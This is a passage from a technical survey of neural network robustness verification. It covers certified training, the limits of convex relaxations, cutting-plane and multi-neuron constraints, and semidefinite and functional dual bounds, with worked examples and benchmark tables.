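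Such a loose bound trains surprisingly well. Later evidence on training does not support the 2019 claim by Salman and colleagues that tighter estimates should "without a doubt, in all cases" lead to better results. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report that IBP is still the most effective approximation to train with. They attribute the weaker results of tighter relaxations to loss surfaces that are less smooth, have jumps, or are sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their own comparison is more mixed. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bound on the final layer, had higher certified accuracy than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$ (57.11 against 55.99 per cent) but lower at $8/255$ (32.59 against 35.28).

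### What a tight bound costs

Mao and colleagues retuned each method on the same seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives accuracies in per cent. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss under attack.

| Task | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Adversarial | 99.47 | 0 of 10 images | 98.97 |
| | IBP | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.27 |
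| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | Adversarial | 88.67 | 0 of 10 images | 72.41 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | Adversarial | 78.71 | 0 of 10 images | 35.93 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

On MNIST the reply works almost perfectly. IBP training lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points, and certified accuracy is within 0.01 points of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 these two figures are also close, but at $\epsilon = 2/255$ the IBP network's clean accuracy is 21 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, and its accuracy under attack is 16 points lower, so it has become easier to verify partly by becoming a worse classifier. MTL-IBP loses less accuracy but has a wider gap, 3.3 points, between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

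The verifier in these tests used branch and bound, so it can certify more images than LP-ALL alone would. Ten images are also too few to show that adversarially trained networks can never be certified. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports tests on 500 images per network, with up to ten minutes for each image. The verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the images for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 2/255$, but 17.4 per cent for an adversarially trained network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, at $\epsilon = 1/255$.

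De Palma used these networks as teachers, adding a loss term to certified training that pulled the activations before the student's last affine layer towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, this raised the average clean accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and the certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent. One such student withstood attacks on 70.7 per cent of the test images, close to its teacher's 73.3 per cent, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the 500 images. The teacher's clean accuracy was 88.2 per cent, still about 7 points higher than the student's.

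Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched each method's settings automatically and compared the best trade-offs they found. Many published configurations were poorly tuned, and the advances of recent years were far smaller than they had appeared, especially at larger perturbations. SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attack point, generally did best at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

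Much larger networks and training sets have widened the gap between certified and uncertified robustness. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports a best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 of 74 per cent, from a model trained on 300 million generated images. That is about twice the certified accuracies at $8/255$ in the table, but part of the difference comes from data and model size, so it does not measure the relaxation gap.

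### Can training always make the bound exact?

For some functions, no choice of weights gives a ReLU network that a given convex relaxation bounds exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions these are for different relaxations. IBP fails even for convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, while the triangle relaxation succeeds for them. With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) recall in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

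This has to mean exact bounds on every input box, because it is easy to make the bounds exact on a single box by changing the network. Let both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$, and write their maximum as $f = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the largest value of $f$ is 1. Adding a neuron to make the output $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - f)$ caps the value at 1 and makes the upper and lower bounds exact. But if the inputs lie in $[0, 0.5]$, the extra neuron has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

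A classifier needs good bounds on a different box around each image, so a correction for one box does not help much. But these bounds only have to be positive, so a network that separates the classes by a wide margin can tolerate a loose relaxation. The theorem therefore does not directly limit certified accuracy. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training with relaxations of several neurons at once may work better, since every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that these relaxations bound exactly, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

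## Which formulations go beyond the common optimum, and does duality hold for them?

A verifier can raise the common optimum by adding constraints that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. In the running example, the relaxation lets both ReLUs output 1.5 at the input $(1, 0)$. No real input gives a total above 2, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \;\le\; |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2| \;=\; 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \;\le\; 2.$$

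Adding $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$ to the relaxed problem raises its minimum from $-0.5$ to $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, the exact answer.

The enlarged problem is still a linear program, so its dual has the same optimal value and finite multipliers attain it. Let $\gamma \ge 0$ be the multiplier on the new constraint. When the other multipliers are optimal, the bound is $-0.5 + \gamma$ for $\gamma$ up to 1 and $2.5 - 2\gamma$ for larger $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 1$ is optimal.

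Such constraints are hard to find. Here, finding the largest value of $y_1 + y_2$ is the verification problem itself, so a verifier needs constraints that it can derive with less computation. It must also guarantee that they are valid, because solving the dual does not reveal a false one. For example, the false constraint $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ would give a dual value of 1.5, which is above the true minimum.

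### One ReLU together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU's output as a function of its pre-activation alone. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Mixed-Integer Programming Formulations for Trained Neural Networks*, treat it as a function of all the neuron's inputs and take the convex hull over the box that contains them. For the two neurons of the running example, the upper sides of this hull are

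$$y_1 \le \min(x_1 + 1,\; x_2 + 1), \qquad y_2 \le \min(x_1 + 1,\; 1 - x_2).$$

The upper side of the first triangle, $(x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$, is the average of $x_1 + 1$ and $x_2 + 1$, so it is at least the smaller of them. Summing $y_1 \le x_2 + 1$ and $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$ gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$. These constraints therefore close the gap in the running example, although each involves only one ReLU.

The original formulation has an extra on-off variable for each neuron, which may take any value between 0 and 1 in the relaxation. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson give an equivalent description without this variable. It can need up to 1,260 inequalities for a neuron with ten inputs, and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ for one with 100. But a verifier only needs the inequalities that its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. At the relaxed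 optimum of the running example, with $x = (1, 0)$ and $y_1 = 1.5$, this search returns $y_1 \le x_2 + 1 = 1$.

Tjandraatmadja and Anderson use the inequalities in two verifiers. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to the linear program in three rounds. FastC2V is a form of bound propagation that replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated inequality. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images for each network, excluding misclassified images. The table gives the number of images verified for four of their seven networks, with the average time per image in brackets.

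| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (9 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

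FastC2V verified more images than the triangle linear program on every network except the large convolutional one, and was faster on all of them. On the first network, even OptC2V verified only about half of the images that withstood the attack.

### A dual with exponentially many multipliers

Each inequality has its own multiplier, so the dual of this relaxation has exponentially many variables. Setting a multiplier to zero is equivalent to dropping its constraint, so a solver can use a small subset of the constraints and still get a valid bound. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) present two solvers based on this idea in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*.

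Active Set starts from the multipliers of the triangle relaxation. After a fixed number of supergradient steps, it finds the constraints that the current minimiser violates most and adds their multipliers. Its memory use grows as it adds more multipliers.

Saddle Point avoids this by storing a few sums over the multipliers, from which it can compute the dual function. It needs a cap on the total of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low weakens the bound. In the running example, suppose we put a multiplier $\beta$ on $y_1 \le x_2 + 1$ and on $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$, and keep the outputs in $[0, 2]$. For $\beta$ up to 1, the bound is

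$$2.5 - 4(1 - \beta) - 2\beta = -1.5 + 2\beta.$$

With $\beta$ capped at 0.5, the dual bound cannot exceed $-0.5$, while $\beta = 1$ gives the exact minimum. Because the relaxed problem is a linear program, some finite cap is always high enough. Finding one could take several full runs of the solver, so De Palma and colleagues set the cap heuristically.

They also tested the solvers inside branch and bound, on 100 properties for each of the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives average times, with the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit in brackets.

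| Bounds for each case | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual of the triangle relaxation | 827 s (19%) | 534 s (12%) | 253 s (4%) |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s (7%) | 170 s (3%) | 227 s (2%) |
| Active Set, 600 steps on hard cases | 360 s (6%) | 181 s (3%) | 148 s (1%) |
| Gurobi, one added constraint per neuron | 949 s (15%) | 762 s (6%) | 800 s (2%) |

On the base network, 100 steps of Active Set reduced the average number of cases from 68,582 to 9,472. With 1,650 steps, the average time rose again on all three networks, because the extra pruning did not make up for the slower bound computation.

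### Constraints that join neurons and layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extend bound propagation to any linear constraint on pre-activations, activations and on-off variables, from any layers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each constraint a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ and adds its penalty to the backward pass. With the constraint $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$, the pass in the running example starts from

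$$2.5 - y_1 - y_2 + \beta\,(y_1 + y_2 - 2),$$

which is 0.5 at $\beta = 1$. The split multipliers of β-CROWN are a special case, with constraints such as $z \le 0$.

Zhang and colleagues get the constraints from CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, with branching switched off. Such solvers routinely generate cutting planes, constraints that tighten the linear program without excluding any solution in which every on-off variable is 0 or 1. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. The verifier adds new constraints as they arrive and bounds the easiest cases first, leaving the harder ones until it has stronger constraints.

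On the same three networks, GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties in an average of 4.1, 3.0 and 3.9 seconds, compared with 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds for β-CROWN. Most of the difference on the base and wide networks comes from five properties that β-CROWN did not finish, each counted as 3,600 seconds. On a harder set of 30 properties from the 2021 verification competition, GCP-CROWN verified 23, while the best competing tools had verified 11. Attacks had found counterexamples for three of the 30.

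Shmuel and Katz instead derive constraints for just two or three neurons in one layer, which they select with a score adapted from branching rules. One of their constraints for the running example would have the form

$$\big(y_1 - \tfrac12 z_1\big) + \big(y_2 - \tfrac12 z_2\big) \le d.$$

They find $d$ by bounding the left-hand side separately for each on-off pattern and taking the largest bound. In the four patterns here, the left-hand side equals $x_1$, $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $-x_1$, so $d = 1$. The two triangles alone give only $d = 2$. Since $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, the constraint gives $y_1 + y_2 \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, which again closes the gap.

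They added this step to the verifier Marabou, to run once before the search. With it, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 using its usual bounds. When they derived constraints for nearly all neurons, Marabou solved only 94, because the derivation took too long. They implemented this full version themselves, so the result does not show how well other multi-neuron verifiers would do. On one network, which contained products and softmax, the full version solved all 36 queries, while the partial method solved 29.

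### What these relaxations cannot express

Suppose a verifier could compute the convex hull of each whole layer, with all its neurons together. Mao and colleagues show that some networks would still have a relaxation gap. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1, 1]$ and the first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

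The rest of the network outputs $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ are both possible values of $(u_1, u_2)$, but their midpoint $(1, 1)$ is not, since $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$ whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1, but any convex relaxation of the first layer must include $(1, 1)$, where the output is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove that point.

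Multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as we like. Constraints that span several layers can fix this example, but they fail again if we insert layers that copy their input between the two halves of the network. Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction below 1, there is a network on which every relaxation that spans at most that fraction of the layers fails. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh, and they checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Strong duality holds for each of the linear programs in their ReLU theorems, so the remaining error is a relaxation gap.

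The choice of variables in a constraint can matter more than the number of neurons it covers. For the network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with inputs in $[0, 1]$, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. The k-ReLU relaxation, which joins up to $k$ unstable neurons, gives the same bound because the network has only one. If the constraint on that neuron may also involve $x_2$, the hull includes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, and the upper bound becomes 1, which is exact. The hull of Anderson and colleagues also contains this inequality. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that, for every continuous piecewise linear function of a single input, multi-neuron relaxations can exactly bound some one-layer network that computes it.

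Layer hulls can also reduce the number of case splits. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound never needs more final cases with layer hulls than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. In their comparison, the single-neuron verifier closes a case only when every neuron in it is stable. Real verifiers close a case as soon as its bound is positive, so the theorem does not predict their running times.

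### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, also keep track of products of neuron values. Their method starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y\,(y - z) = 0.$$

For the running example, we collect the values in a vector $v = (1, x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2)$. The matrix $P = vv^\top$ has an entry for every product of two of them, and we write $P[y_1x_2]$ for the entry for $y_1x_2$. All the network's constraints are linear in these entries. The only non-convex requirement is that $P$ have rank 1, as every matrix of the form $vv^\top$ does. The relaxation replaces this requirement with the weaker one that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means that $P$ gives a nonnegative value to the square of every linear combination of the entries of $v$.

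This is enough to prove the running example robust. For each neuron, expand $(2y - z - \sqrt2)^2 \ge 0$ and use $y^2 = yz$. The result is a quadratic upper bound on the ReLU:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2 + 2}{4\sqrt2}.$$

When we add the bounds for the two neurons, the products $x_1x_2$ cancel, because $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$. Hence

$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; x_1 + \frac{2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 4}{4\sqrt2} \;\le\; 1 + \sqrt2,$$

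and the margin is at least $1.5 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.086$. Some matrix $P$ satisfies all the constraints and attains this value, so it is the minimum of the semidefinite relaxation. It is well above the layer-wise optimum of $-0.5$ but still below the exact minimum of 0.5.

The relaxation is exact if and only if some optimal $P$ has rank 1, because its first column then contains the values from a real run of the network. In the running example, $P[x_2] = 0$ but $P[x_2^2] = 1$ at the optimum, which is impossible for a single value of $x_2$. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions for exactness in networks with a single neuron or a single layer. It studies DeepSDP, a verifier that solves the dual of such a relaxation, so an exact primal makes DeepSDP exact only if strong duality also holds.

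### When the semidefinite dual matches its primal

Feasibility is enough for strong duality in a linear program, but not in a semidefinite one. For example, minimise $s$ subject to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & s & 0 \\ s & t & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & s + 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ being positive semidefinite.}$$

The zero in the corner forces $s = 0$, so the minimum is 0, while the best dual value is $-1$. Changing the corner entry to a small $\delta > 0$ makes $s = -1$ feasible with $t = 1/\delta$, and the value function jumps down.

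Slater's condition rules out such gaps. For a network's relaxation, it requires strict feasibility, meaning that some feasible $P$ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and satisfies the inequalities strictly. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) states a version that requires both the primal and the dual to be strictly feasible. Azuma and colleagues use a different sufficient condition, which requires that both problems have optimal solutions and that the dual's optimal solutions form a bounded set.

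If a neuron's output has an upper limit of 0, the relaxation is not strictly feasible. The relaxation then requires $P[y^2] \le 0$, which puts a zero on the diagonal of $P$, so $P$ cannot be positive definite.

However, this does not create a duality gap. Ueda and colleagues prove that the diagonal entries of every feasible $P$ are bounded, because $y^2 = yz$ implies $P[y^2] \le P[z^2]$ and so bounds on the input carry over to each layer in turn. A positive semidefinite matrix with a bounded diagonal is bounded, so the compactness argument for convex relaxations applies too. In the example with a gap, $t$ could grow without limit, which cannot happen in a network with bounded inputs. The semidefinite relaxation therefore resembles the layer-wise one, for which Salman and colleagues showed that Slater's condition can fail without creating a gap.

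Dual attainment can fail. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which is always 0, and minimise $-y$ with an upper bound of 0 on $y$. The relaxed minimum is 0. Loosening $P[y^2] \le 0$ to $P[y^2] \le \delta$ for a small $\delta$ lowers the minimum to $\delta - \sqrt\delta$. The drop is 99 times $\delta$ at $\delta = 0.0001$ and 999 times $\delta$ at $\delta = 0.000001$. This ratio grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches 0, so no finite multiplier is large enough to attain the dual optimum.

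Removing the neuron from the optimization problem fixes this, and verifiers routinely remove neurons whose upper limit is known to be 0. Ueda and colleagues argue that the difficulty remains because this preprocessing misses some neurons that are always off. But their proof requires the stated upper limit to be 0, and a missed neuron has a positive one. In this example, any positive limit restores strict feasibility.

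### Deep networks and the cost of solving

Even if a strictly feasible matrix exists, it may be so close to singular that a solver cannot use it. Ueda and colleagues measured how far $P$ can be from singular for networks with 20 neurons per layer. On MNIST, the average fell from about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with two layers to $4 \times 10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten layers, the few runs that finished gave slightly negative averages. The true value cannot be negative, so these results are rounding errors and do not show whether strict feasibility is lost or only very weak.

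The solver fails in either case. The table shows the share of MNIST problems for which an interior-point solver brought the primal and dual values within $10^{-6}$ of each other. LayerSDP is a later version of the relaxation that includes the triangle constraints.

| Layers | Original relaxation | LayerSDP | No limits on hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% |
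| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Removing the limits on the hidden neurons helped most, and it weakened the bounds only slightly in the cases Ueda and colleagues could compare. The quadratic description of the ReLU doesn't need these limits, unlike the triangle relaxation. The bound of 0.086 in the running example uses only the limits on the inputs.

A first-order dual method can avoid interior-point solvers. Moving the linear constraints into the objective with multipliers gives a Lagrangian that is a constant plus a linear function of $P$, whose coefficients form a symmetric matrix $M$. If $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the Lagrangian's minimum over positive semidefinite $P$ is $-\infty$. But if the diagonal of $P$ sums to at most $T$, the linear part is never below $T\min(0, \lambda_{\min}(M))$, where $\lambda_{\min}(M)$ is the smallest eigenvalue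 of $M$, so every choice of multipliers gives a finite bound. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) use a penalty of this kind in their solver SDP-FO.

It is still slow. Zhang and colleagues list it as verifying 43.4 per cent of the images on an adversarially trained MNIST network, taking more than 20 hours per image. GCP-CROWN verified 72.0 per cent, taking about 20 seconds per image.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) takes a single quadratic constraint from the semidefinite approach and uses it in bound propagation, with one extra parameter per layer. A simple case shows the benefit. Suppose the pre-activations of $n$ neurons satisfy $\sum_i z_i^2 \le \rho^2$. Each can reach $\rho$, so separate limits allow the outputs to add up to $n\rho$. For any $\tau > 0$, however, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) \le \tau z_i^2/2 + 1/(2\tau)$, and therefore

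$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) \;\le\; \frac{\tau\rho^2}{2} + \frac{n}{2\tau}.$$

With $\tau = \sqrt n/\rho$, the bound equals $\sqrt n\,\rho$, the true maximum. For 100 neurons, this is a tenth of the bound from separate limits. The advantage disappears if the values fill a box, because the smallest ball around a box of half-width $\epsilon$ has radius $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$, so the bound is $n\epsilon$, the same as with separate limits.

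### Multipliers that are functions

An ordinary multiplier charges for the violation of $z = Wx + b$ in proportion to its size. Berrada and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, allow any function $\varphi$ of the layer's values instead. In the running example, write $Ax$ for the vector $(x_1 + x_2,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and add $\varphi(Ax) - \varphi(z)$ to the exact objective. This term is zero whenever $z = Ax$, so weak duality holds as before, and the dual function is

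$$\min_{z \in [-2,2]^2} \big\{ 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \varphi(z) \big\} \;+\; \min_{x \in [-1,1]^2} \varphi(Ax).$$

The bound depends on how much freedom $\varphi$ has:

| $\varphi(z)$ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| $-\tfrac12(z_1 + z_2)$ | $-0.5$ |
| $-\tfrac12(z_1 + z_2) - \dfrac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{4\sqrt2}$ | $0.086$ |
| $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | $0.5$ |

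The linear function gives the layer-wise optimum, the quadratic one gives the semidefinite bound, and the last one gives the exact minimum.

Strong duality for the exact problem also holds in deeper networks. Let $F_l(x)$ be the margin that the remaining layers compute from activations $x$ in layer $l$, and let $F_l$ be the multiplier function for that layer. Passing $x$ through one more layer does not change the final margin, so $F_{l+1}$ at the next layer's output equals $F_l(x)$. The two terms cancel in every inner problem except the one over the network's input. That problem minimises the margin over $\mathcal{S}$, so the dual value equals the exact minimum.

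The proof also shows a drawback, since the inner problem over the input is now the original verification problem. The quadratic $\varphi$ in the table leads to an easy problem only because the products $x_1x_2$ cancel. In general, even minimising a concave quadratic over a box is NP-hard. A verifier can replace each inner minimum with a proven lower bound, and the total is still a valid bound. But the best choice of $\varphi$ then depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the inner problems, and a more flexible function may give a worse result.
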